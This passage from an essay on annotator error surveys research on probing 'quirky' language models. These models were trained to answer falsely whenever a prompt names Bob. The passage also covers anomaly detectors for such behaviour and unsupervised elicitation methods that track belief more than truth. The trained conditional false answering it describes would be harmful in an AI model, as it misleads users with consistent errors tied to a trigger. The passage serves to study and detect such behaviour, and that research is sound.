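Researchers have studied systematic errors by training models to make them. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers and trained eight language models on each, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice, but followed a plausible but faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. For example, in addition problems, Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. Bob's labels were therefore wrong in a consistent way, like those of annotators who share a mistake, rather than at random.

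The researchers wanted to know whether a model still represented the right answer when it gave Bob's answer. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's contexts. Each score below is the probability that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.

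| Probe | Average score on hard questions |
|---|---|
| Trained on Bob's labels, tested in Bob's contexts | 0.53 |
| Best method trained on Alice's easy questions, tested in Bob's contexts | 0.79 |
| Trained on correct labels, tested in Alice's contexts | 0.87 |

The best method recovered about 75% of the gap between Bob's errors and the truth, and 89% when the questions weren't harder than those in training. Recovery on hard questions ranged from 40% for science questions to 92% for questions about which hemisphere a city is in, excluding two datasets whose scores were too close to compare. Some probes followed the model's output instead of the truth in the networks' later layers.

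These results are encouraging because they show that a model can still represent the truth while giving systematically false answers. But the experiment was easier than the problem of a shared error, because its training data included Alice's correct labels, and a pool in which everyone is wrong would provide none. Some of the prompts also asked whether Bob "thinks" that a city is a capital or has a certain population. Answering those with Bob's mistaken belief is arguably truthful, so it is less surprising that the model kept the facts separate from his beliefs.

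Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learned what the models' internal states looked like on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's contexts from Alice's with an average score of up to 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that such detectors were partly responding to the absence of the name Alice. They used 16 names for people who answer correctly and 16 for people who make Bob's mistakes, and tested the detectors on names not used in training. Adding names made detection harder or no easier in all but one dataset.

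No detector in the later study worked for every model and task. On questions other than arithmetic, the average scores for Llama 3.1, one of the two models, were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Johnston and colleagues also tried a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, but it did not work well either.

A developer could try to avoid annotators' mistakes with methods that need no human labels for the hard questions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Some looked for answers consistent with one another, and others learned from easy questions with reliable labels. When the task was to tell right from wrong solutions to math problems, most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points if the prompt mentioned that a character agreed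 with a randomly chosen solution. Adding odd punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points. On a set of political statements, nearly all the methods followed a statement's political leaning more than its accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

Methods without labels seem to find whatever distinction is most prominent in the model, and what people believe may be more prominent than what is true. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed where nobody knows the right answers, so these methods still need testing on claims with known answers.

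### Losing what the better-informed annotators know

A developer who wants to remove annotators' influence could penalize a model whenever its answer depends on who labeled the claim, but this can make the model worse. Suppose nine annotators believe that Los Angeles is west of Reno, and the tenth, Ida, is a geographer who knows that it isn't. If the model has no information of its own and has to give the same answer whether it learns from Ida or from one of the others, it will tend to follow the nine. The penalty then removes the only correct label along with the individual errors.

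Majority votes among AI models show how much knowledge a group can lose in this way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The comparison with the best single model is better evidence of a loss than the share of questions that at least one model got right (98.4%), which exaggerates what the group knew. If the questions had four options, 15 independent random guesses would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

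Discussion doesn't necessarily lead a group to adopt a correct minority's answer. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), groups of AI models exchanged answers to hard questions. When a minority was correct, the majority overruled it in 71% to 100% of cases. On questions about common misconceptions, groups of different models scored 0.60 to 0.66, while their best members scored 0.71 to 0.77. People may change their minds for better reasons than these models do, so the percentages may not apply to annotators.

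Asking annotators how many others will agree with them can preserve a minority's knowledge. The "surprisingly popular" method selects the answer that gets more votes than people predict. Suppose 30% of a pool knows that Los Angeles is east of Reno and expects 20% of annotators to say so, while the other 70% expects 10% to say so. The average prediction is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%. The actual share is 30%, so the method selects the correct answer even though most people voted against it. The method relies on informed people knowing that they are in the minority, and it can't help if nobody in the pool knows the answer.

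The developer could also use claims with known answers to learn which annotators to trust on which subjects, and give Ida's labels more weight on geography. The model would then become more accurate but fail a simple test of invariance across annotators, because her labels would affect its answers more than other people's. When the model has no other information about a claim, it can only learn the answer from labels, so ignoring them would leave it with nothing to report. Invariance across annotators is therefore more useful as a test to interpret alongside accuracy than as a training goal.
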